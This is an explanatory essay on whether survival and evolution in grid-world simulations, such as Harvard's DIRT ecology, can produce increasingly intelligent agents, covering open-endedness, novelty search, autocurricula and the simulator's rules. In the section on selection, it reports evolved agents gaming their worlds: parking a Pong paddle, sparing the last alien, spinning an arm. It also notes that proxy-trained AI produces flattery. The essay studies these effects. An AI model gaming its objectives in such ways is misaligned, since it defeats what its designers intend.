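# Can survival and evolution in grid-world simulations produce increasingly intelligent agents?

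## What is claimed when agents are said to evolve intelligence in a grid world?

Researchers in artificial life try to recreate the processes of living things in software, robots or chemistry. For decades they have built simulated worlds in which small programs feed, breed and die, and some suspect that such a world could produce intelligence without anyone designing it or training for it. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) reports an unusually large experiment of this kind, run at Harvard with populations of over 60,000 simulated individuals. It concludes that ecological and evolutionary pressures, in a rich environment, "may provide a natural pathway for the development of increasingly intelligent artificial agents".

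In *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, written for a general audience, John (2026) asked the question behind the experiment, which was whether people must always teach an artificial intelligence or whether one can emerge from the pressure to survive. John was writing for the Kempner Institute, the Harvard centre where Aaron Walsman led the work. AI systems are usually taught, in the broad sense that someone defines a goal and a training procedure adjusts the system to meet it better. The Harvard conclusion points to another route, but it combines several claims in one sentence, and evidence for one may not support the others.

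### Worlds, agents and policies

A grid world is a simulated landscape of square cells, like a chessboard, which a computer updates in discrete time steps. A cell may hold food, water or an agent. In *DIRT*, Wang, Van Amburg and colleagues describe the simulator behind the Harvard experiments. They chose a grid, which is a coarse model of nature, because it suits the hardware and software built for training neural networks. A single graphics processor can therefore run more than 10,000 agents at once.

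An agent is one simulated individual. At every step it receives numbers that tell it, for example, whether there is food in its cell and which way it is facing. It then takes one action, such as turning, stepping forward, eating or reproducing. The rule that turns the numbers into an action is called its policy, and here it is a small artificial neural network. The program multiplies the incoming numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, and repeats this through further layers to produce a probability for each action. The weights determine how the agent behaves. They are random at the start of a run, so its behaviour is aimless at first. Each of the Harvard agents has roughly 10,000 to 25,000 weights.

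An agent that has gathered enough resources can reproduce. The child inherits a copy of its parent's network, which the program mutates by adding a small random amount to each weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* lists variation, inheritance and reproduction among the conditions for evolution by natural selection. The simulation has all three, since mutation produces variation, copying provides inheritance, and agents reproduce at different rates because some find more food than others. The program doesn't rank the agents, so selection happens only through which agents die and which reproduce.

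In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the designer writes a rule that gives the agent a numerical reward based on how well it is doing, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to collect more reward over time. Many grid worlds are built for this purpose, so we can't tell how agents acquired their behaviour just from the fact that they live in a grid. Wang and colleagues, in their comparison of simulators, class Neural MMO 2, a grid world with thousands of agents, as reward-based and their own simulator as free of objectives.

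### Two foragers

A hypothetical forager can sense whether food is in the cell ahead and can either step forward or turn. Its weights are random, and it happens to step forward half the time when food is ahead.

Suppose first that the designer gives the agent one point per meal. After each meal, the learning algorithm makes the actions that led to it a little more probable. The probability that the agent steps forward when food is ahead rises from 50% to 55%, then 60%, and eventually nearly 100%. A single individual has improved during its lifetime. Unless the designer has also programmed hunger, an agent that never eats misses out on points but is otherwise unaffected.

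In a version without points, every step uses one unit of energy, a meal restores ten, and a forager at zero dies. A forager that has saved thirty units produces a child and gives it half its energy and a copy of its weights with small random changes. No forager improves during its life, so one born with a 50% tendency to step towards food keeps that tendency until it dies. But one of its children may have a tendency of 48% and another of 53%. The second eats slightly more often, reaches thirty slightly sooner and tends to leave more descendants, which start from 53%. After enough generations, most of the population walks straight to food.

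Both procedures can produce the same forager, but they differ in how they treat behaviour the designer did not anticipate. With points, killing a neighbour for the food it carries is worth learning only if it leads to more meals. Any habit can spread without points if it leads to more descendants, even an unintelligent one such as sitting still where food happens to grow. The foragers also share one food supply, so each improvement changes the problem the others face. An ecological simulation is one in which agents must find resources to survive and reproduce, and change the world for one another as they do so.

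Bejjani and colleagues distinguish their work from genetic algorithms, an established optimisation method that also uses evolution, because they do not score their agents. An engineer using a genetic algorithm could let a hundred foragers run for a thousand steps, count their meals and breed only from the best ten. The meal count would serve as a score, just as a reward does.

Research on reinforcement learning with several agents often starts from a stochastic game, which consists of a set of agents, the possible states of the world, the available actions, a rule for the probability of each next state, and a reward function. Bejjani and colleagues change this definition only slightly, replacing the reward function with a population function, Γ(s), which specifies which agents are alive in state s and who their parents are. They call the result an ecological game.

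Whether this leaves the agents with no goal at all depends partly on how "goal" is defined. The designer still decides how much energy an agent gains from a meal and loses by having a child, and those decisions strongly influence which behaviours help it survive and reproduce.

### What "intelligent" can mean here

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) compares six kinds of definition, including IQ scores, learning efficiency and the ability to predict, and finds none that is widely accepted. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) draws on what dozens of earlier definitions have in common to offer an influential one: an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

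Intelligence is hard to define in terms of goals in a world where nobody has set any. Legg and Hutter concede in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that without an objective, an agent's intelligence would have no observable consequences. An observer can instead judge agents by survival and reproduction, even though no number in the program represents them. On this working definition, an agent is more intelligent the better it uses information to act in ways that help it survive and reproduce across varied situations.

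Both halves of that meaning exclude some successful agents. A forager that always walks straight ahead and often bumps into food does well without using information. A forager that has evolved to turn left after every meal, because food on its particular map lies in a ring, would do badly on any other map. Legg and Hutter also treat intelligence as a property of an individual agent, so population growth alone is not a sign of it, since more food would also make a population grow. Formal measures of intelligence demand more than this, but the plain meaning is enough to show what evidence a claim of evolved intelligence would need.

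### What "open-ended" means

The term "open-ended" has two senses in this research. Wang and colleagues use it in their comparison for a simulator that has no built-in objective. In the older sense, it describes a process that keeps producing new kinds of things. A simulator with no built-in objective can still stop producing new kinds of things if its agents find one way to survive and keep to it for the rest of the run. Only the older sense bears on whether intelligence keeps growing.

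Researchers have not agreed on a definition of open-ended evolution. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) traces the phrase to 1991 and quotes several definitions with very different requirements. One, by John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, requires only that the possible types far outnumber the individuals in a realistic population. Any population of neural networks meets this definition, since the possible settings of 10,000 weights outnumber any population a computer could hold. Tim Taylor's 1999 definition is much harder to meet, because it requires the system's components to keep evolving new forms without stopping at some optimal or stable position.

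In *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025) describe the main split as between researchers who are satisfied with continual novelty and those who also want complexity to grow without a preset limit. The second group then has to say how to measure complexity. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) states that truly open-ended behaviour will move outside any measure chosen beforehand, which is a further difficulty for anyone who wants a fixed test.

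Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, try to avoid this by bringing in an observer. They define a system as open-ended to a given observer if and only if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable to that observer. ℓ(t, T) is the observer's error in predicting what the system produces at time T after seeing everything it produced up to an earlier time t.

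- **Novel:** for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ at which the expected error is larger, E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However far ahead the observer looks, something harder to predict is coming.
- **Learnable:** for any t < t′ < T, the expected error falls with a longer history, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Having seen more helps.

A television showing random static fails on novelty, because nothing more surprises the observer once they have learned the statistics of the static. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary new channels, it fails on learnability, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer as well as the system. Hughes and colleagues imagine a machine that keeps designing new aircraft. It is open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, but not for a mouse, which cannot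 learn from the designs, or for a superintelligent alien, which finds nothing new in them.

In a grid world, the products could be the policies or behaviours present at successive times, and the observer could be a researcher watching them. Every run eventually stops, so the researcher can establish at most finite open-endedness, Hughes and colleagues' term for open-endedness up to some time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent trained on a huge range of automatically selected tasks, whose novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

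A system can meet this definition without its agents becoming more intelligent. Suppose each agent carries a number that has no effect on its life, and each child's number equals its parent's plus a random amount with mean zero and variance v. For an observer who has followed one line of descent up to generation t, the best prediction for a later generation T is that the number will not change, and the expected squared error is v(T − t). This error grows with T and shrinks as t approaches T, so the number remains both novel and learnable indefinitely, while the agents' capabilities stay the same. Hughes and colleagues could reply that the observer chooses the error measure, and that a sensible observer would ignore this number. That is fair, but it means that the observer, rather than the definition, determines what counts as progress.

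Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, make this criticism more generally, arguing that an agent can keep generating novel and learnable policies without improving its performance. They propose measuring how much information about the environment an agent needs to reach a given level of expected reward, and calling an environment open-ended if some agent can keep increasing that amount at a steady rate. Tying open-endedness to improved performance seems right, but the definition requires a reward, so anyone applying it to an ecological simulation would first have to choose a substitute, such as the number of surviving offspring.

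### Three claims of rising strength

The most modest reading of the Harvard conclusion is that useful behaviour evolves without a reward. To support this, researchers need to find behaviour that helps agents survive, that the random founders lacked, and that selection rather than luck produced. The long foraging trips and predation that Bejjani and colleagues report are evidence of this kind. The claim would fail if evolved agents did no better than the random founders, or if the same behaviour appeared just as often in a run with selection switched off.

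A stronger claim is that larger worlds and richer senses make such behaviour more likely. Testing it requires many runs that differ in only one respect, because chance early in a run can wipe out a population or change how it evolves. Bejjani and colleagues varied their worlds from 64 × 64 to 1024 × 1024 cells and tested agents with and without a compass and vision. Evidence for this claim shows how reliably a behaviour appears. If foraging trips evolve in nine runs out of ten instead of five, the agents that make them are not necessarily cleverer.

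The strongest claim is that agents become "increasingly intelligent", which can mean two things. Agents might grow more intelligent the longer a single world runs, which is close to what artificial-life researchers hope for from open-ended evolution. Or they might grow more intelligent each time someone builds a bigger or richer world, but reach a limit in each one. Walsman's hopes, as John reports them, are of the second kind. He hopes that as the experiments grow, agents may begin to show behaviour comparable to that of an octopus or a bird. Walsman says "We don't know yet" whether that would take an enormous world or just a small, well-designed one.

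Both readings require a measure of intelligence and repeated increases in it, whereas the modest claim requires only one improvement over random behaviour. Results from earlier systems are discouraging, especially for the first reading. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) reports that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau of complexity and stay there.

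## Why would the pressure to survive produce intelligence without a set task?

The argument combines four premises from different researchers. First, natural selection produced intelligence on Earth without anyone setting that as its task. Second, a fixed objective can steer a search away from what its designer wants. Third, competing agents keep creating new problems for one another. Fourth, agents change their world, so their descendants face different pressures. If all four hold, a world in which agents only have to stay alive could continue to require more of them, and those that used information better would leave more descendants.

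The whole argument takes for granted that selection can work when nothing in the program ranks the agents.

### Selection without a score

Suppose two lineages, A and B, live in a world with plenty of food and room. At each step, births exceed deaths by 10 per thousand agents in A and by 12 per thousand in B, perhaps because B's agents turn towards food slightly more often. Their growth rates are then 0.010 and 0.012 per step. A lineage that starts with N₀ agents and grows at rate r has N₀eʳᵗ agents after t steps, so the ratio between the two changes like this:

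B(t) / A(t) = (B₀ / A₀) × e^((0.012 − 0.010)t)

After 1,000 steps the exponent is 0.002 × 1,000 = 2, so the ratio has grown by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If the lineages began equal, B now makes up 88% of the agents. The program never compared the lineages, and two extra agents per thousand each step would be hard to notice by watching the world.

This growth can't last long. Starting from one founder each, A would have about 22,000 agents after 1,000 steps and B about 163,000. Together they would outnumber the largest Harvard populations, which were a little over 60,000, shortly after step 900. The Harvard world has a fixed amount of biomass and every agent needs a fixed share of it to exist, so the population has a ceiling. Once a world is full, births can only replace deaths, and the average growth rate falls to zero.

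The two lineages' growth then depends on how crowding affects them. If it lowers both rates equally, the gap of 0.002 remains. When B makes up 88% of the population, it still grows by about 0.0002 per step while A shrinks by about 0.0018. But crowding may affect them unequally. If B leads because it rushes between abundant meals, it wastes energy when meals are scarce. A then starts to outgrow B although neither lineage has changed, because growth in a full world depends on a lineage's neighbours as well as its own behaviour.

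*Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidgall and Hays, 2021) shows this whole process in a row of 32 cells. Each organism was a small neural network that had to balance a pole on a moving cart, and it died if the pole fell. At every step, each organism had some chance of copying itself, with mutations, into a neighbouring cell, but the copy failed if that cell was occupied. Once the row filled up, the organisms that lived longest had the most chances to reproduce.

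The first 200 organisms survived about 100 steps on average. Around the 225th, the average jumped to 1,500, and after the 300th an organism appeared that never dropped its pole. Its descendants soon filled the row. Selection had produced a perfect solution without a score, but it then stopped because no organisms died, which left no free cells for new ones to be born in. For intelligence to keep growing, the organisms have to keep facing new problems.

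### Evolution has done it once

In *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, Zare (2026) bases the case on biological evolution, which Zare describes as the only documented process to have produced general-purpose intelligence without a designed objective. The abstract of *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* also describes natural evolution as open-ended, with no final objective.

This applies to simulations only if evolution does not depend on the chemistry of living things. Zare draws on the psychologist Donald Campbell and the biologist Richard Dawkins to argue that it does not. Campbell argued in 1960 that blind variation followed by selective retention underlies every process that gains knowledge. Dawkins proposed in 1983 that Darwinian selection will arise wherever there is replication, variation and selection. The pole-balancers support both claims in a very simple case.

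Most living things survive without a brain, so the fact that intelligence evolved in nature does not explain why selection favoured it, or show whether selection would favour it again in a grid world. The remaining premises are meant to answer these questions.

### When the objective points the wrong way

Survival is an indirect route to intelligence, but defining intelligent behaviour and selecting for it directly can fail. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) explains that an objective rewards whatever looks closer to the goal, even though the route there may lead through stages that look further away. The paper gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To escape, you first have to push your fingers together, which would lower your score if you were judged on the distance between them. The paper calls a problem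 deceptive when following the objective is unlikely to lead to a solution in reasonable time.

Their main test used simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steered each robot, using six sensors that measured the distance to obstacles and four that showed the direction of the goal. One version of the experiment bred the robots that finished nearest the goal. Another used novelty search, which ignores the goal and breeds the robots that end up somewhere unusual. The novelty of a robot x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours,

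ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

where the neighbours μᵢ come from the current population and an archive of earlier robots that were novel in their day. "Distance" here compares the places where two robots finished. A third version selected robots at random.

| Maze | Selecting for closeness to the goal | Selecting for novelty | Selecting at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
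| Hard, with dead ends near the goal | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the medium maze, novelty search reached the goal after about 18,000 trials on average, compared with about 56,000 when selecting for the goal. In the hard maze, selecting for the goal was no better than selecting at random.

This is good evidence that a reasonable-looking objective can be useless, but weaker evidence that survival can replace it. Random selection also has no objective, and it failed in 36 of 40 runs, so the gain came from rewarding novelty. A survival-only world keeps no archive of past behaviour and doesn't reward being different. Novelty search also depended on the maze being enclosed. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, robots could keep being novel forever by wandering off in slightly different directions, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, against 2 of 100 for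 objective-based search.

Survival can be deceptive in the same way. Lehman and Stanley cite biologists and other researchers who argue that strong selection can hold back complexity, because some improvements require a series of harmful intermediate steps and selection removes the individuals that take them. For example, a grid-world agent that has evolved to walk towards distant food but not to find its way back to water dies of thirst, even though it is halfway to a valuable skill.

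### Competitors as a source of new problems

The pole-balancers ran out of problems to solve because their task never changed. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) argue that other agents can supply new problems. They imagine a solitary player who places black stones on a 19 × 19 grid, trying to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to put stones all along the edge, after which there is nothing left to learn. With an opponent who places white stones, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

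Researchers who train agents on one task after another need a constant supply of good tasks, which are slow to invent. Leibo and colleagues call this the "problem problem". They propose that new challenges keep arising in nature because each species' innovations change the environment to which the others must adapt. "Autocurriculum" is their term for a sequence of challenges that agents generate for one another as they adapt. An agent doesn't have to be curious or explore on purpose. It keeps doing what works until others adapt to it and that behavior stops working.

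In a world of foragers that carry food, an agent that attacks its neighbours can take what they carry. As attackers spread, noticing and avoiding neighbours becomes useful. Once most agents do that, only stealthy attackers get enough to eat. Each habit makes the next one useful. Agents trained by reward have also gone through similar sequences, for instance in simulated hide-and-seek.

But the sequence need not lead to greater intelligence. Leibo and colleagues point out that in games like rock-paper-scissors, evolving populations tend to cycle through the same strategies. Paper spreads because rock is common, scissors spread because paper is common, and then rock returns, so the agents keep adapting without making lasting progress. Lehman and Stanley list two other ways that experiments with competing populations have failed. The two sides can settle into a mediocre stalemate, or one can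 get so far ahead that the other can't learn anything from losing.

Designers of programs that learn a game by playing against themselves often guard against such cycles by having the program play a varied set of its older versions as well as the latest one. Leibo and colleagues suggest that cultural memory does the same for humans, since people can learn from what earlier generations worked out. The Harvard agents have neither safeguard and inherit only their parent's network, so when a lineage dies out, its tricks are lost. If scissors disappear from such a world, a later generation can lose to them again. Competition can therefore keep a population adapting indefinitely, but whether the agents also become more capable depends on their retaining earlier gains.

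### Agents that change the world for their descendants

Agents also alter their physical surroundings and then have to adapt to the result. Leibo and colleagues give the example of early photosynthesising organisms, which were the main source of atmospheric oxygen and so made possible all the later life that depends on it. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, count this process among the mechanisms that generate diversity.

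Bejjani and colleagues describe a run set on a beach, in which agents needed water, energy and biomass and had no compass. Some agents living in the sea moved onto land by accident, could not find their way back and died there, leaving their biomass behind. By step 50,000, the uneaten biomass on land had nearly doubled. By step 125,000, almost all the biomass in the world was on land, and the sea could no longer support a large population.

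The beach now held a great deal of food for any agent that could walk inland, eat and return to the water. The designers had not put it there, and agents had much less to gain from the trip at the start of the run. The deaths of earlier agents had created both the problem and the reward for solving it. However, no lineage in this run learned to collect the food, and the last agent died around step 185,000. Strong pressure to acquire a skill does not guarantee that mutation will produce it.

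### Is survival a reward by another name?

A sceptic can accept all this and still argue that a survival-only world has a task. Perhaps the task is to leave descendants, and evolution is one more method of maximising reward.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) presents the best-known version of the view behind this objection. Silver and colleagues hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that acts to minimise hunger needs perception to pick out good nuts, memory to find the ones it has buried, and some social skill to mislead thieves. This simple goal requires many abilities because the squirrel's environment is complicated. They add that many other goals, such as survival time and reproductive success, would require similar abilities.

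If they are right, pressure to survive can produce intelligence, as advocates of simulated ecologies conclude, but survival isn't special. Hunger or a kitchen robot's score for cleanliness could also produce intelligence, because it would come mostly from the richness of the environment.

Hamidi and Deacon argue against treating survival as a reward to maximise. An agent that maximises reward seeks as much of something as possible, whereas an organism only has to stay within the limits that let it survive and reproduce. Many ways of living meet that requirement, and no single scale ranks them all. Hamidi and Deacon quote Lehman and Stanley's phrase "grass does not preclude grasshoppers" and conclude that the question of which is better has no answer.

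They also argue, more technically, that a single reward can't express some goals. Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible while keeping its average risk of death no higher than 2% a day. Foraging in the open brings ten units of food at a 4% risk, and hiding brings no food at no risk. Its best plan is to forage on a random half of days, for an average of five units at 2%. A single reward would give points for food and subtract points for risk. The animal should then forage every day if a day in the open has a positive total, and never if the total is negative. If the total is zero, every plan scores the same. No choice of points makes foraging on half the days the single best plan.

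That is a real limit on rewards, but it applies to an animal with a fixed risk budget, and a simulated ecology sets no such budget for its agents, which either die or survive. An observer can also rank any two lineages in the same grid world by counting their descendants, at least for the present mix of neighbours. Survival looks most like a threshold when the world is empty, but it looks more like a contest as the world fills, because a viable lineage then also has to hold its place against others that breed faster.

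Other replies to *Reward is enough* disagree about whether evolution optimises a single objective, reproductive fitness. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) accepts that it does, but argues that the organisms it produces balance many objectives at once. *Reward is not enough* (2022) rejects the claim, arguing in part that most genetic variation makes no difference to fitness.

Training by reward can improve an agent within its own life, while selection can improve only its descendants. In a simulation, this practical difference matters more than the dispute over the word "reward". The objection therefore doesn't make evolved intelligence any less possible, but it leaves open what advantage selection has over training by reward, given that selection is slower.

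### Selection favours whatever breeds

A more damaging objection is that the behaviour that survives best may be stupid. Schmidgall and Hays, who think survival can produce intelligence, give some of the clearest examples. They turned the video game Pong into a survival world where an organism died if the ball got past its paddle. The population found a spot where the paddle could stay still forever, because the programmed opponent always returned the ball to the same place. In Space Invaders, the organisms shot every alien but one, because killing the last alien would end the game and their lives.

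Schmidgall and Hays call such solutions creative. Dodging the last alien's fire takes some skill, but a parked paddle uses no information and would fail against any other opponent. If agents are more intelligent when they use information better across varied situations, selection here moved the population away from intelligence.

They found that worlds in which organisms must keep gaining energy are less open to such tricks, though not immune. A simulated robot arm that had to touch targets to stay alive evolved to spin wildly, sweeping over every place a target could be. When Schmidgall and Hays made movement use up energy, the arm evolved to reach slowly and precisely instead. They had changed the rules to remove a behaviour they did not want, much as an engineer would repair a faulty reward.

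Pong's opponent never adapted, and a motionless paddle would plausibly soon become easy to beat if the opponent evolved too. But the argument then depends on competitors ruling out simple solutions faster than selection finds new ones. Lehman and Stanley report that innovation in earlier survival-only worlds eventually seemed to slow, which is not encouraging.

### A proposal for growing intelligence

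In a position paper that is the fullest recent statement of the case, Zare tries to design a world in which that race never ends. Zare proposes this as an alternative to how companies now train AI, arguing that training towards stand-ins for what people really want causes faults such as confident falsehoods and flattery. Zare wants the researcher to become a cultivator who sets up an environment and lets intelligence grow there, a change Zare calls the "OMEGA Shift".

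The inhabitants would be small neural networks of 5 to 50 nodes, living on a grid whose opposite edges join. Their food would be data: number sequences, text, wave signals and random noise. Each unit would have an energy budget E, which changes at every step:

E(t+1) = E(t) + αCV − βK − γ

V is the amount of data the unit processes, and C rises as the unit predicts the next data more accurately and with fewer active nodes. K measures the resources its computation uses, and γ is the energy it loses just by existing. The researcher sets the constants α, β and γ. A unit disappears when its energy reaches zero, and one with enough spare energy can split it with a mutated copy of itself.

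Units would also emit processed data, which others could consume. Zare expects food chains to form, with some units living on raw data, others on those units' output, and so on. Whenever a producer changed, its consumers would have to adapt, so no unit could solve its environment permanently. Zare therefore predicts that analogy, curiosity and a division between fast and slow thinking will emerge.

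Zare concedes that the energy equation formally acts as a fitness function, but compares it to gravity acting on objects rather than a teacher marking an exam. Zare argues that because the equation refers to no human goal, it leaves no gap between a measure and an intention for agents to exploit. The comparison is not entirely convincing, because nobody chose the strength of gravity in the hope of getting intelligence, whereas this equation rewards accurate, economical prediction because Zare thinks intelligence will follow. The cultivator still wants intelligence, and the units can thrive without developing it. Zare acknowledges that survival may favour memorising short patterns or idling on easy data.

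The paper reports no experiments. It lists six predictions instead:

- units will specialise in particular kinds of data;
- fewer of them will process random noise;
- food chains will form;
- separate runs will produce different populations;
- networks will grow larger on average;
- units will spend less energy for each improvement in prediction.

Several of these predictions could come true without much intelligence. If the rules starve units that feed on noise, then avoiding noise follows almost directly. Networks that start small could grow on average through random mutation alone, because they have more room to grow than to shrink. Testing that prediction therefore requires a comparison run in which survival is random. Lasting food chains would be stronger evidence, since they would show units creating new problems for one another. Even then, it would need to be tested whether the units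 at the top could do anything that those at the bottom could not.

### What our own existence can tell us

Zare starts from the fact that evolution has produced intelligence once, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that it is subject to an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

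We can't infer how often evolution produces intelligence from the fact that it did so on Earth. Anyone who wonders about the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved. That would be true whether it evolves on one in ten planets with life or one in a billion, provided the universe is large enough for it to happen somewhere.

One way to soften this conclusion is to adopt a theory of reasoning from one's own existence that favours hypotheses with more observers. On some such theories, our existence does suggest that intelligence evolves easily, though philosophers disagree about whether to accept them. Another way is to look for evidence from evolutionary events that were not necessary for us to exist. Octopuses and crows solve problems well, and their abilities evolved largely on separate branches from ours, which suggests that reaching that level from our common ancestors was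 not extremely unlikely. This evidence doesn't show how likely the earlier steps were, such as the evolution of nerve cells, or the later steps from a crow's level of intelligence to a human's.

Evolution on Earth shows that selection for survival can produce intelligence, and competition and a changing world are plausible reasons why. It doesn't show how likely another world is to do the same, or how much computation that would take. Estimates of the computation needed to repeat evolution often start from Earth's history, which is a run that succeeded. If only one such run in a thousand succeeds, repeating the result would take about a thousand runs on average. Earth's success also may not carry over to a smaller world, where every agent may have a network of fixed size and the whole landscape may be a single habitat, such as a beach.

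## How does one of these simulated worlds work?

The Harvard experiments run on DIRT (Distributed Intelligent Replicator Toolkit), a program with two parts. The world keeps track of the landscape and the agents' bodies and works out the effects of the agents' actions. The second part, which Wang and colleagues call the population algorithm, holds the agents' networks and makes a new one for each newborn. At every step, the world sends the population algorithm the agents' sensor readings and a list of births, deaths and parents, and gets back the agents' actions. A researcher could therefore change the rules of heredity, or replace evolution with reinforcement learning, and keep the same landscape.

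DIRT can also simulate weather, seasons, smells and sounds. Bejjani and colleagues describe a simpler world that consists of terrain, water, two other resources and the agents.

### Terrain and water

Every cell has a rock height, r. At the start of a run, the program sets a sea level, z, and fills each lower cell with water up to that level, so the depth is max(z − r, 0). If the sea level is 5, a cell with rock at height 2 gets three units of water and a cell with rock at height 6 stays dry. The researchers used this rule to build six landscapes: an ocean, a beach, an island, a lake, an isthmus and a channel.

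The water then flows downhill. A cell's altitude is its rock plus its water. If it stands higher than a neighbour by Δ and holds w units of water, the amount that runs into that neighbour in one step is

min(αΔ, w/4),

where α is a flow rate between 0 and 1. Each cell exchanges water with four neighbours, so the limit of a quarter prevents it from losing more water than it has. With α at 0.5, a cell that holds one unit and stands 0.2 above its neighbour loses 0.1 to it. If it stood 2 above, the formula would give 1, but the limit allows only 0.25.

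Agents use up water as they act, and the program puts it back on the ground, where it runs down to the nearest sea or lake. This refills the seas and lakes but leaves dry land dry, even if many agents die of thirst there.

### Biomass and energy

Biomass is the material that agents are made of. Its total never changes during a run. It lies on the ground until an agent eats it, and it returns to the ground when the agent dies. Unlike water, it stays where it falls. An agent can have a child only after collecting enough extra biomass to build the child's body.

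Energy grows slowly on free biomass and disappears when agents use it. In the main experiments, a quarter of the cells started with biomass, and the growth rate was 0.01.

These rules make a growing population reduce its own energy supply, because biomass inside an agent produces none. Suppose a world has B = 1,000 units of biomass and each agent holds b = 1 unit. Each free unit produces g = 0.01 units of energy per step, and each agent burns e = 0.01. These are illustrative numbers, and they assume that agents find all the energy there is. With N agents, production is g(B − bN) and consumption is eN. The two balance when

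N = gB / (e + gb) = 10 / 0.02 = 500.

There is enough biomass for 1,000 agents but only enough energy for 500. If the agents evolve to waste less energy and burn 0.005 per step, the population balances at about 667. A population can therefore grow because its members use energy more efficiently, even with no added food.

### Health and death

An agent has up to 10 health points and starts life with 5. It can use energy and water to heal, and each point uses 0.1 units of energy. If it runs out of something it needs, its health falls quickly. Aging also does a little damage, which increases over time, so even a well-fed agent eventually dies. When an agent's health reaches zero, everything it was carrying drops into the cell where it stood.

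Agents in the Harvard world age and die, so a successful agent's biomass always becomes available again for new agents. This prevents what happened to the pole-balancing organisms, which stopped evolving after they stopped dying and filled their row of cells.

### What an agent can sense and do

The agents have up to four sensors, and the researchers switch some of them off to test their effect. An internal sensor reports the agent's age, health and supplies. A second sensor reports the resources in the cell where the agent is standing. A compass shows which of the four directions it is facing. Vision gives it a 7 × 7 picture of the cells around it, with three numbers for each cell's colour and a fourth for its height relative to the agent, or 196 numbers in all. The researchers also tried other picture sizes. Without vision, an agent can't detect food or a neighbour even one cell away.

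At each step, it takes one of nine actions:

- It can rest, which uses the least energy.
- It can turn clockwise, turn anticlockwise or step forward one cell. A step fails if another agent is in the cell or tries to enter it at the same moment.
- It can eat biomass, take in energy or drink water, which are three separate actions. Each moves a fixed amount from the cell to its stomach, as long as there is room.
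- It can attack, which does 10 points of damage to every agent in the 3 × 3 square in front of it. That is enough to kill any of them.
- It can reproduce, if it has enough to give to a child. The child appears directly behind it.

After an attack, the victim's supplies fall where the victim stood, and the attacker gets food only if it walks there and eats them before another agent does. The program has no single "hunting" action, so a lineage can evolve to hunt only if its networks link attacking, walking and eating together. The researchers switched attacking off in some experiments, including those on the beach.

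### How the network chooses

The program scales the sensor readings to between −1 and 1. Each sensor has its own set of weights, which turns its readings into 64 numbers, and the program adds these across all the sensors to get 64 sums. The sums pass through two layers of 64 units each, where a unit outputs zero if its weighted total is negative. A final set of weights produces a score for each action.

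The standard network has 22,465 weights, or 22,145 without the compass. The compass adds 320 weights because it has four inputs and one constant term, each with one weight for every one of the 64 sums.

The agent doesn't always take the action with the highest score. If action a has score zₐ, its probability is

P(a) = exp(zₐ/τ) / Σ exp(z_b/τ),

where the sum runs over all the actions b and τ, called the temperature, controls how random the choice is. Suppose only two actions are possible, with scores of 2 for eating and 1 for stepping forward. At a temperature of 1, the agent eats 73% of the time. At 0.5, it eats 88% of the time. The temperature mutates along with the weights, so evolution can make a lineage more or less predictable.

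The network has no memory, so an agent's action probabilities are the same whenever its sensor readings are the same. An agent on the beach cannot remember how far it has walked or where it last drank. Its body can partly make up for this. A lineage with a compass could evolve to walk inland while its water is high and turn back when its water runs low, using its water level in place of memory.

The network also stays the same throughout the agent's life. Aaron Walsman told John that "the only way an agent changes is through mutation", which happens when a parent's network passes to its child.

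### One agent's life

The table follows an agent born in shallow water. The health points and the amount of resources that healing uses come from the main experiments, and the other numbers are illustrative. Every action uses 0.01 units of energy, and each mouthful provides 0.4 units of energy or biomass. A child needs one unit of biomass for its body and receives one unit of energy. The table leaves out drinking, which is easy in the sea.

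| What happens | Steps | Energy afterwards | Spare biomass | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is born | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 5 |
| It walks to some food and heals on the way | 20 | 0.30 | 0 | 10 |
| It takes two mouthfuls of energy and two of biomass | 4 | 1.06 | 0.80 | 10 |
| It walks to more food | 30 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 10 |
| It takes two mouthfuls of energy and one of biomass | 3 | 1.53 | 1.20 | 10 |
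| It reproduces | 1 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 10 |

Healing takes half the energy that the agent has at birth, and 20 steps of walking use another 0.2. If it had walked for 50 steps before its first meal, it would have had no energy left. The agent must also choose to reproduce, so a network that forages perfectly but never selects that action leaves no descendants.

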